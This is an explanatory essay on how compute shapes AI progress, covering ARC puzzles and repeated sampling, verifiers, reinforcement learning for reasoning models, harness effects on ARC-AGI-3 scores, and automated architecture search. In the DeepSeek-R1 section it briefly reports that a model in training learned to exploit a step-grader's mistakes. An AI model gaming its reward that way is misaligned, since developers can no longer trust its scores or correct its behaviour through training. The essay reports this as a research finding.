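Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation. The field may have found ideas that work at large scale because it was scaling up. Researchers with no prospect of more compute would have little reason to look for such ideas and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might work on improving small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent, and find gains that nobody has looked for. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments cannot rule this out, because they tested components that builders of large models had adopted, which would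 mostly exclude ideas that help only small models.

The historical record is a poor guide to how fast algorithms would improve with compute held fixed. Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought calculates that efficiency relative to the LSTM rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 as compute grew, but would have risen only 155-fold if compute had stayed at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Nearly all of that 155-fold gain comes from the transformer itself. This matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. One proposed international agreement would also restrict research on algorithms, partly because the compute needed for a given capability seems to fall threefold each year. If most of that fall depends on larger runs, a limit on their size would remain effective for longer than the agreement's drafters expected.

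Compute also affects whether researchers recognise a good idea. A method that is slightly worse than the old one in a small test may be far better in a large run, and a laboratory that can run only small tests will reject it. Forethought observes that at 2026 scale, even a badly built transformer might beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, instead of the 1,000 possible with a well-built one, so nobody could overlook it. With enough compute, researchers need less skill to see that an idea works, but someone still has to think of it and try it.

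## The ARC puzzles: buying answers with repeated attempts

The simplest way to get more out of a trained model is to run it on the same problem many times. This takes compute, but no new idea or further training. The ARC puzzles provide an unusually long record of how much repeated attempts can help. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published them in 2019 as a test meant to resist both memorising and brute force.

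### What an ARC task asks

An ARC task usually shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to fill each closed shape with yellow, or to slide the largest object to the nearest wall. The solver then gets a new first grid and must draw the second with every cell correct. Recent contests allow two guesses.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at one task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can reach almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or training on enough examples. He designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills from a given amount of knowledge and experience. The tasks therefore assume only what young children know, such as how to count and recognise objects. Each task has its own rule, and the tasks used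 to score contests are kept secret, so systems cannot rely on memorised answers.

Guessing the grid directly is hopeless, since even a 10 × 10 grid in ten colours has $10^{100}$ possible versions. A program can instead search for the rule, using the example pairs as a verifier, because any rule that fails to reproduce them is wrong. Chollet varied the rules widely to make that search large.

### From hand-written operations to sampled programs

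Johan Sokrates Wind won the first ARC contest, in 2020, with brute force. He hand-coded 142 grid operations, such as cropping, mirroring and picking out one colour. His program applied them in sequences of up to four and looked for results that matched the examples. There are about 407 million sequences of four, and adding a fifth step would have multiplied that number by 142. The program saved work by merging sequences that produced the same grids. It solved about 20% of the secret tasks.

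ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet later started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, found that the entries in the 2020 contest, taken together, had solved 49% of the secret tasks. Most of those entries used similar searches, so brute force could solve about half of the test, given a good enough list of operations.

In June 2024, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research replaced the hand-written list with a language model. He had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each task, some of them revisions of earlier programs that had come close. He ran every program on the examples and took a vote among those that fitted. This solved 50% of a sample of public tasks. On a separate set that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models, his method scored 43%, while GPT-4o scored 5% when it answered directly.

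GPT-4o had learned a lot about programming and everyday patterns, so 8,000 of its guesses were more useful than hundreds of millions of blind combinations. More guesses still helped, but Greenblatt found that each doubling added only about three percentage points. At that rate, going from 50% to ARC Prize's target of 85% would take nearly 12 more doublings, or about 26 million programs per task.

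### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 1\%$ and $k = 250$, the chance of at least one success is about 92%. With $p$ equal to one in a million, the chance after 250 attempts is about 0.025%, and reaching 92% would take about 2.5 million attempts. Repetition can make a rare success reliable, but only if the model already succeeds sometimes. A better idea often works by raising $p$.

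The formula also explains why scores on a whole test rise so slowly. Suppose a test has three problems, on which a model succeeds once in ten attempts, once in 1,000 and once in 100,000:

| Attempts per problem | Average chance of solving a problem |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 70% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each hundredfold increase in attempts yields about one more solved problem. The chance of solving any single problem rises from near zero to near certainty over a fairly short range of attempts, but the average across problems rises in a roughly straight line on a logarithmic scale. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues show in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) that this averaging produces smooth scaling when a test contains enough problems with very low chances of success per attempt.

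### Why the verifier decides the matter

Bradley Brown, Jordan Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, an open model from DeepSeek fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts, it produced at least one working fix for 56%, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Automatic tests could pick out the working fixes, so the extra attempts were useful in practice.

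Repeated attempts helped much less when nothing could check the answers. On a set of mathematics problems, the share for which a small Llama model produced the right answer at least once rose from roughly 80% with 100 attempts to over 95% with 10,000. To pick one answer from the many attempts, the researchers tried taking the most common answer and having another model grade the attempts. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. For over half the problems, the model had produced a correct answer but the method didn't select it.

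Voting fails when the right answer is rarer than some particular wrong answer, and more attempts then make that wrong answer more likely to win. On a set of programming contest questions, some of the weakest models in the study produced no correct solution in 10,000 attempts, so even a perfect verifier could not have helped them.

An imperfect verifier also sets a limit that extra attempts cannot raise. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and mistakenly accepts a fraction $f$ of wrong ones. If the user takes the first answer it accepts, the chance that this answer is correct is

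$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. With $p = 20\%$ and $f = 1\%$, 96% of accepted answers are correct. If $f$ stays the same, that share falls to about half when $p = 1\%$, and to about one in 10,000 when $p$ is one in a million. A hard problem therefore needs a much stricter verifier than an easy one. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument and reports that, on standard programming benchmarks, weaker models more often produced wrong code that passed the supplied tests.

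ARC's examples are a good but imperfect verifier, because a program can reproduce three example pairs with a rule that fails on the test grid. Greenblatt therefore needed a vote among the programs that fit the examples.

### What o3 cost

In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. With six attempts per task, it scored 75.7% at an estimated cost of $20 a task. With 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute, it scored 87.5%, roughly halving the share of tasks it failed. OpenAI had included part of ARC's public training set in o3's training, and did not explain how the system chose among its attempts.

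At the first price, o3's larger run would have cost about $3,400 a task, though ARC Prize later estimated $4,500. A year after that run, ARC Prize verified a score of 90.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro at $11.64 a task, about 1/390 of the $4,500 estimate. Prices reflect hardware and profit margins as well as methods, but a fall this large in one year means that most of o3's attempts made up for something that later models did better.

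The sixfold run is also more important than the 1,024-fold one for understanding progress. GPT-4o had scored 5% when it answered directly. No plausible number of extra votes explains the gap between that and the sixfold run's 75.7%, and OpenAI had changed what happened inside each attempt.

### Moving the search into training

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, the training program has a model try each problem several times, checks the final answers, and adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The trained model needs fewer attempts because its developers have already done much of the searching during training. AlphaZero's training similarly reduced the search it needed for each move.

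Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe an unusually simple version. They started with DeepSeek's large language model and gave it mathematics and programming problems, with no human examples of reasoning to copy. For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers. A simple program marked each one by comparing the result with the known answer or by running tests, and gave a small reward for the right format. If $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, training strengthened that answer in proportion to

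$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

With one success in a group of 16, the successful answer gets about +3.9 and each failure about −0.26. If all 16 fail, every reward is the same and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16, while one that succeeds once in a million attempts has almost no chance. This training, like repeated sampling, therefore works only if the model can already do the task occasionally.

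The model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and to 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 64 answers. Its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches, though no one had shown it how. Its answers also mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples and further stages of training for the released model.

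The researchers also report abandoning two more elaborate methods. In the first, a second model graded each step of the reasoning. The researchers found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct, and the model being trained learned to exploit the grader's mistakes. The second was a tree search like AlphaGo's. A chess position offers about 35 moves, while a language model can choose from over 100,000 tokens at every point, and the researchers could not train a network to judge half-finished reasoning reliably. Both methods needed a reliable way to check partial answers, which the researchers did not have. Checking only the final answer gave the model less information but made cheating much harder.

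This supports Sutton's preference for simple methods that use computation, but only when the starting model is strong enough. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME when DeepSeek applied similar training to it directly, and 72.6% when it was trained on R1's answers instead. As with Stockfish and the chess network, copying a stronger system was a much better use of compute for a small model, as long as the stronger system already existed.

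Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches new skills. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after it. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This suggests that training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve, while making them unable to solve some they had solved only rarely. *ProRL* (2025), a reply from Nvidia researchers, found that longer training on more varied tasks let a small model solve some problems that its original version never solved, however many attempts the researchers gave it. The first result may therefore apply more to short training runs than to the method in general.

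### Does reinforcement learning scale badly?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in October 2025 that reinforcement learning is an extremely inefficient use of compute and that the gains it could produce with little compute were nearly over. He began with two charts that OpenAI had published for o1, its first reasoning model. Letting o1 think with 100 times more compute raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training. OpenAI's later chart for o3 shows a similar rate. The score rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase in training.

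Ord then compared this with ordinary training on text. He treated 100 times more text training, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next, as worth about 1,000 times more thinking. If reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as thinking does, matching one such step would take a million times more reinforcement learning. This figure is very rough. With Jones's exchange rate for the board game Hex, 100 times more training would be worth about 225 times more search, and the increase in reinforcement learning would fall from a million times to about 50,000.

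Ord thinks reinforcement learning is inefficient because a model may write thousands of tokens and receive only a mark of right or wrong at the end, whereas in ordinary training it gets a correct answer for every token. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute.

The early gains still took little extra compute because companies had started with so little reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as the earlier training, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times larger. Ord thought that xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that other companies were close. DeepSeek's figures are consistent with a small starting point, since the reinforcement learning and related work for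 R1 took only about 5% as many processor hours as training the underlying model.

Ord concluded that most further gains would have to come from longer thinking. Developers pay for training once, but users pay for longer thinking every time they ask a question.

Critics replied that Ord had drawn strong conclusions from a few charts, some with no numbers on the compute axis. They also expected companies to find more efficient methods, though it is hard to include undiscovered methods in a forecast. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, based on experiments that used more than 400,000 processor hours. They found that performance follows an S-shaped curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. Some changes in method only made a model approach its ceiling sooner, while others raised the ceiling. With a well-chosen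 combination of methods, they could predict the result of a run of 100,000 processor hours from its early part. The levelling off supports Ord's view, but the differences between methods mean that the slope on his charts could change with better ones.

Progress has continued since then, and the 390-fold fall in the price of a high ARC score came within months of Ord's essay. But finished models also improved through better data, larger networks and better software around them, so their scores don't establish how well reinforcement learning scales. Ord could be right about reinforcement learning and still be wrong to expect slower progress overall.

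### A network with seven million parameters

Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, did surprisingly well on ARC with a very small model. Her Tiny Recursive Model, described in *Less is More* (2025), has about 7 million parameters, roughly 1/100,000 as many as DeepSeek-R1. It scored about 45% on the first version of ARC and 8% on the harder second version, ahead of many large language models of the time. The paper won first place in ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards.

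The network keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, both as lists of numbers. It uses the puzzle, the draft and the notes to update the notes six times, then revises the draft. Each round has three of these cycles, and the network runs for up to 16 rounds. It has only two layers, but each round passes information through them 21 times, equivalent to 42 layers of processing. Reusing the same few parameters allows many steps of reasoning without giving the network the capacity to memorise much.

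Making the model larger lowered its accuracy when training examples were scarce. With 1,000 training examples of difficult Sudoku puzzles, a four-layer version scored 79.5%, while the two-layer version scored 87.4%. Here, the designer's idea for reusing parameters helped more than adding parameters did.

The small parameter count makes it easy to underestimate how much computing the system needs and how specialised it is. It trained for about three days on four powerful processors, using hundreds of altered copies of each puzzle, including the example pairs from the test puzzles. To answer a puzzle, it attempted many recoloured and rotated versions and chose the most common answer. It can only do the kind of puzzle it trained on, while a language model can attempt ARC and thousands of other tasks. Later work suggests that small networks can do better still. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026)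 reports that a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch reached 35.69% on a public leaderboard for the second version of ARC.

### ARC-AGI-2: attempts that learn from failure

Chollet and his colleagues released that second version, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. They left out tasks that the 2020 programs could solve and added rules that combine several steps or depend on context. OpenAI's released version of o3 scored only about 3% on it.

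Systems improved mainly by using what went wrong in earlier attempts. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report that Chollet co-wrote, calls this pattern a refinement loop. A system writes a candidate program, runs it on the examples, finds where the result is wrong, and revises the program. Each attempt starts from better information than the last, so $p$ rises. In December 2025, ARC Prize listed a refinement system that Poetiq had built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro as scoring 54% at $30 a task. The same model without the loop scored 31% at 81 cents a task, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20.

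The yearly contest measures method better because entries must run offline within a fixed limit on computing time. The best score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in December 2026, and four teams passed 85%. Contestants cannot have made that gain simply by buying thousands of times more attempts, but they could start from newer open models, whose training compute other people had paid for. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), describes a system built from open-source AI that ran without internet access.

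### ARC-AGI-3: when attempts cost points

The third version, from March 2026, penalizes failed attempts. Each task is a small video game that people can solve without instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid and a list of permitted actions, and must work out the rules and the goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, so a program that wins by trying everything scores badly.

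The best model score at launch was 0.51%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78%. GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day in September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The two results come from different harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and its task. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write, and loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations to make room. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at several settings for how much the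 model reasons:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Keeping the model's reasoning helped far more than having it reason harder. With the adapter and the lowest setting, Astra beat its best result in the Standard harness by 34 points. On games it solved both ways, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens. Without the adapter, the model had apparently been using much of its compute to work out again what it had already understood. More reasoning also lowered the total cost in these settings, possibly because a model that thinks before it moves needs fewer moves. This is an exception to Ord's worry about the cost of reasoning.

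The adapter seems a fair way to measure what Astra can do, because it supplied memory but no knowledge of the games, and a person playing them remembers the plan between moves. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies' models because it tests them all under the same conditions. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9%, achieved with the adapter, to Sol's 7.8%, achieved without it.

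Better memory accounts for only part of that gap, because the newer model was also much stronger. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the effect of the same two features on GPT-5.6. Sol scored 13.33% on the public games in the Standard harness, and tripling that gives only 40%.

More ambitious engineering could make up for much of the difference between models. Zeng and colleagues built a harness that has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against everything seen so far, and plan inside it. Attempts inside the program use compute but no actions, and the record of past moves serves as the verifier. They report that Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with this harness and no change to its parameters. ARC Prize has not verified the result. The researchers could study the public games while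 building the harness, and they reran the low-scoring games and kept the better result.

Playing through code also worked for small models. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first prize at the contest's midpoint to Tufa Labs, whose small open model played by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs won the contest in December with 72.56%. Faisal reports that month's scores for the leading commercial models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in the Standard harness, at 81.2%. Gemini 4 Argon had the widest gap, scoring 97.5% with the adapter and 49.8% without it.

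### Chollet's view

Chollet, who has never argued that machines could not solve his puzzles, called o3 a genuine breakthrough in 2024. He said it was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), because it failed some tasks that people find easy. His standard for AGI is the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does. By that standard, a high score that takes 1,024 attempts is weaker evidence of AGI than the same score from two attempts.

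At the start of 2026, he still thought that reasoning models depended heavily on what their training had covered. *ARC Prize 2025* argues that they do well where they have both the relevant knowledge and a way to check answers. It also warns that developers' models may have been trained on a great deal of ARC-like material. Gemini 3, for example, correctly used ARC's number-to-colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it.

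With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing many more actions than people, even in games it could win. In an analysis that Chollet reviewed, ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but did not call it AGI, because the games are small and have fixed rules and definite goals.

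When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it describes the series as a way to find whatever people can still do better. That offers some answer to critics who complain that a new test follows whenever a model passes the old one. The next version, planned for early 2027, will test whether a system can invent ideas as well as apply known ones. That will be harder to score, because few new ideas can be checked as easily as a puzzle answer, which an example pair or a won game can confirm.

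## Searching for a design: automated search and research experiments

New ideas for AI systems are expensive to check, because somebody usually has to train a system to find out whether the idea works. The cost of searching for a design is the number of candidates tried multiplied by the cost of testing each one. If a fraction $p$ of the candidates work, a searcher who picks at random will try $1/p$ of them on average before finding one. With a test that costs $c$, the expected bill is

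$$\text{search cost} = \frac{c}{p}.$$

Suppose one design in a million works and each test takes $10^{15}$ FLOP. The table shows how some changes would affect the cost, using invented numbers:

| Change | Candidates tried per success | FLOP per test | Search cost in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10²¹ |
| Exclude 99% of the candidates, all of them bad | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁹ |
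| Test on a problem 100 times smaller | 1,000,000 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁹ |
| Propose working designs ten times as often | 100,000 | 10¹⁵ | 10²⁰ |
| All of these | 1,000 | 10¹³ | 10¹⁶ |

The savings multiply, so together they cut the compute needed 100,000-fold. But each one requires some knowledge, and the test that uses less compute is also risky. If it rejects the designs that work, searching for longer with the same test will not find them. Wrongly passing bad designs is a smaller problem. If the test passes one bad design in 1,000, about 1,000 will get through, and giving each of them the full test adds only $10^{18}$ FLOP.

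### Neural architecture search

The designer of an image network has to choose the number and size of the filters in each layer and how the layers connect. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, Zoph and Le (2016) had a second network, called the controller, make these choices. The controller generated a design one choice at a time. A computer then trained each design and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images held back from training. Reinforcement learning adjusted the controller to make the choices behind accurate networks more likely, so its designs improved as the search went on.

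For each layer, the controller picked one of four filter heights, four widths and four numbers of filters, which gives 64 combinations. A 15-layer network therefore has $64^{15}$, or about $10^{27}$, possible sets of filters, not counting the different ways to connect the layers. Zoph and Le, who worked at Google, tried 12,800 designs, training 800 at a time on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, gives the search time as two weeks, while *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) gives 21 to 28 days. These figures imply very roughly one or two days of processor time per design.

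The best network misclassified 3.65% of the CIFAR-10 test images. A human-designed network of a similar kind misclassified 3.74%, and the best human design in the comparison misclassified 3.46%. More than 10,000 days of processor time, with some help from experts, had therefore produced a network about as good as the ones experts were designing by hand. The search itself reached an error rate of 4.47%, and Zoph and Le lowered it to 3.65% by adding 40 filters to every layer.

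Zoph and Le also put a lot of knowledge into the candidate space. Every design used convolution, shortcuts between layers and a method of keeping signals stable, all of which people had invented. Giving the controller more freedom did not necessarily help. The search ended with an error rate of 5.50% when the distance each filter moves between positions was fixed, and 6.01% when the controller could also choose that distance.

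They also searched for a replacement for the LSTM's update rule. The controller tried 15,000 of about $6 \times 10^{16}$ possible rules. Researchers often score language models by perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The best new rule scored 62.4 on a small standard collection of text, while the best earlier model had scored 66.0.

That lead did not last. *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) lists a score of 57.3 for an ordinary LSTM with 24 million parameters, and 64.0 for a model of about the same size that used the discovered rule. People had found better ways to train the old design. These might have helped the discovered rule too, but the search could not have found them because it kept the training settings fixed.

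### Random search in a good space

By 2019, researchers usually searched for one small block and then built a network by stacking copies of it. Li and Talwalkar tested whether the elaborate search methods of the time were better than picking blocks at random. They gave every random design a little training, kept the best quarter, trained that quarter four times as long, and repeated the process.

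On CIFAR-10, random search took nine days on one processor and covered more than 700 designs. The design it selected had an average error rate of 3.03%. DARTS, a leading method that uses gradient descent to choose the operations in a block, had a published error rate of 2.76%. On the text task, random search reached a perplexity of 56.4 and DARTS reached 55.7. A second version of random search, which tested designs with even less computing, scored 55.5 on one run and 56.5 on another, so luck affected the results about as much as the choice of method did.

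Random search can do this well only if good designs are common. Li and Talwalkar tried a few hundred designs on each task, so roughly one in a few hundred must have been good enough. For the text task, their rules allow $8! \times 4^8$, or about 2.6 billion, blocks, while Zoph and Le's space has about 20 million times as many. People had already done most of the searching when they chose the operations, the size of the block and the way to stack it. Zoph and Le had found their controller clearly better than random search, but in the larger space.

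The computing time per test also fell sharply. Fully training one candidate for the text task took half a day of processor time. Stopping the bad ones early cut the average to nine minutes. Weight sharing cut it to about 12 seconds. This method puts all the candidates in one large network and scores each using its weights in that network.

Tests that use little computing power can rank designs wrongly. Li and Talwalkar trained four designs from separate DARTS searches and compared them after 100 passes through the images and again after 600. The design with the lowest error after 100 passes had the highest after 600, so a search that stopped at 100 would have picked the worst of the four. The best design after 600 passes had ranked third after 100.

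Even so, the savings were large. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* describes a search that took less than four hours on one processor and found a network with 2.5 million parameters and an error rate of 2.82%. By that paper's figures, Zoph and Le's search had used over 100,000 times as much processor time to find a less accurate network with 37 million parameters. The processors differed and training methods had improved, so the true ratio is uncertain. But most of the saving came from what researchers had learned about where to search and how to test candidate networks.

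### Starting from school mathematics

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) removed as much of this knowledge as possible. Its candidates were short programs with three parts, which set up the memory, make a prediction and learn from the correct answer. The programs could use 65 operations of the sort people learn by high school, such as multiplying a vector by a number. The researchers left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

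Good programs are extremely rare in this space. To measure how rare, the researchers simplified the problem by fixing the length of each program and allowing only the necessary operations. Even then, only about one random program in ten million could fit a simple linear formula as well as the standard method. For some tasks that are still trivial by machine learning standards, the figure was one in $10^{12}$.

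Real and colleagues therefore used an evolutionary search, as Yudkowsky's imaginary researchers of 1960 did. They started with a population of empty programs. In each round, they drew about ten at random, copied the best, usually made a random change to the copy, and removed the oldest program in the population. On the linear task, evolutionary search was five times as efficient as random search, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Evolution works here because a partly correct program scores better than its rivals, which is not true in the parity puzzle.

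The search also needed a test that took very little computation. The researchers compressed each image to between 8 and 256 numbers and had the programs distinguish two categories. One processor core could then test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second, partly because the software detected programs that behaved the same as earlier ones and reused their scores. The main experiment ran 10,000 processes, so at those speeds five days of searching would cover roughly 10 to 40 trillion programs, about a billion times as many designs as Zoph and Le tried.

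The best program was right 84.06% of the time on pairs of CIFAR-10 categories. A simple two-layer neural network scored 82.22% after the researchers tuned it with as much compute as the whole search had used. The best program contained several known techniques, such as adding noise to the inputs and combining the weights from many training steps. It could not have used convolution, because the candidate space could not express it.

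A separate experiment shows that what evolution finds depends heavily on how the programs are tested. The researchers used small neural networks with random weights to label data, then used evolution to search for a program that predicted the labels. When they tested each program on data from a single network, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When they used up to 100 networks with different weights, no fixed set of numbers could predict the labels for all of them, and evolution produced a program that learns by gradient descent. The search had reinvented backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight affects the error.

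AutoML-Zero is good evidence that compute can replace much of the insight about learning methods, but the search took trillions of trials to produce small programs built mostly from decades-old ideas. People still decided that a program should predict first and learn afterwards, and that it should see one example at a time. The second choice ruled out any technique that works on several examples together. After the search, researchers had to work out by hand what some of the program's numbers did before they could use it on new tasks.

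### Better guesses

In 2025, DeepMind researchers described in *Nature* a search for a reinforcement learning rule, the procedure that determines how a program changes in response to experience. Many copies of a program played a variety of games, and gradient descent adjusted the rule so that they learned to play better. The resulting rule beat all earlier ones on a standard set of Atari games, and it beat several leading methods on tests not used in the search. Gradient descent calculates which way to change the rule, whereas AutoML-Zero had to try changes at random. People chose the games and which parts of the program the rule could control, and the game scores served as the verifier.

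Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to make better guesses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how the model reads some of the better programs found so far and writes changed versions. An evaluator runs and scores the new programs, and the best go back into the pool. Each evaluation has a fixed time limit, so total testing time grows in proportion to the number of calls to the model. Users can reduce these calls by having the model write search programs, which then run at large scale without calling it again.

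A random change to a working program usually breaks it. A language model has learned from a huge amount of code and writing about algorithms, so more of its changes make sense. This advantage comes from the compute used earlier to train the model and the human knowledge in its training text, neither of which AutoML-Zero had.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, cite Google DeepMind's report that AlphaEvolve's discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%. On a very large training run, that saving may be worth more than the cost of the search. But it came from refining a known design, a far smaller change than the move from LSTMs to transformers.

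The user has to state the problem in words, supply a first program and write the evaluator, which AlphaEvolve cannot change. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, says experts guide the user's instructions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) observes that many details of a scientific experiment become clear only once it is under way. It also warns that a run can get stuck in a loop where scores rise slowly by chance without real progress.

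Automated search may need good ideas as well as a good evaluator. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) argues that good ideas are the bottleneck in many areas of science. Its system, DeepEvolve, researches the subject before proposing changes and uses an agent to fix errors in the code. The paper reports clear improvements over evolution alone.

### Laboratories as searchers

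Researchers at AI laboratories search for designs in much the same way, by proposing candidates and testing them in experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments, meaning training that did not directly produce a released model. Other researchers have estimated similar proportions for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

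If these figures are right, training a model takes only about a tenth of the compute its developer uses to produce it. The rest includes failed runs and models that the company never released, as well as the search for new ideas. Even making a known design larger may therefore involve a lot of searching.

Laboratories save computing power by testing ideas on small models, which works for improvements that help equally at every size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that switching from ordinary gradient descent to Adam, a popular refinement, is one such improvement. But the study estimates that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, reaching about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017, roughly ten times what it measured in its smallest comparison.

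Some ideas can even look harmful in a small test. In the invented example of two methods that perform equally well at $10^{12}$ FLOP, the newer one would need ten times as much compute to match the older one's performance at $10^9$ FLOP.

Researchers can reduce the risk of rejecting ideas that help only at scale by training each candidate at several sizes and measuring how quickly it improves with size. If each size takes ten times as much compute as the one before, testing at three sizes takes 111 times as much as testing only at the smallest. Testing such ideas therefore takes a lot of compute even when somebody has already had the right one.

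### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers can save compute by thinking harder about which experiments to run. Economists would measure how well this works with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If researchers' pay rises by 1% relative to the price of compute, a firm that keeps its costs as low as possible will use about $\sigma$% more compute per researcher. In terms of the formula for combining capital and labour,

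$$\sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}.$$

If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, the firm will use about six times as much compute per researcher when $\sigma = 2.58$, 1.4 times as much when $\sigma = 0.5$, and the same amount when $\sigma = 0$. Compute and thinking are substitutes when $\sigma$ is above 1, so enough of one can make up for a shortage of the other, but they are complements when $\sigma$ is below 1, so a shortage of either limits what the firm can do.

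Whitfill and Wu estimated $\sigma$ from the pay, staff numbers and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got 2.58 when they measured research compute in FLOP, which implies that thinking is a good substitute for compute. They got −0.10 when they measured research compute by the number of experiments that a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so by this measure thinking is hardly a substitute for compute at all.

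The results differ because operations became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while large experiments became more expensive. Laboratories used many more operations per researcher, as they would if the two were substitutes. Experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive because those models grew so quickly, yet the share of spending that went to researchers still fell. This suggests that laboratories could not easily replace those experiments with more thinking.

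Which measure is better depends on how large an experiment has to be to give a useful answer. If most good ideas already improve small models, counting operations makes sense. If the best ideas help only at scale, researchers need experiments that grow with the models, and counting large experiments makes more sense. The evidence about transformers favours the second view, at least for major changes in design.

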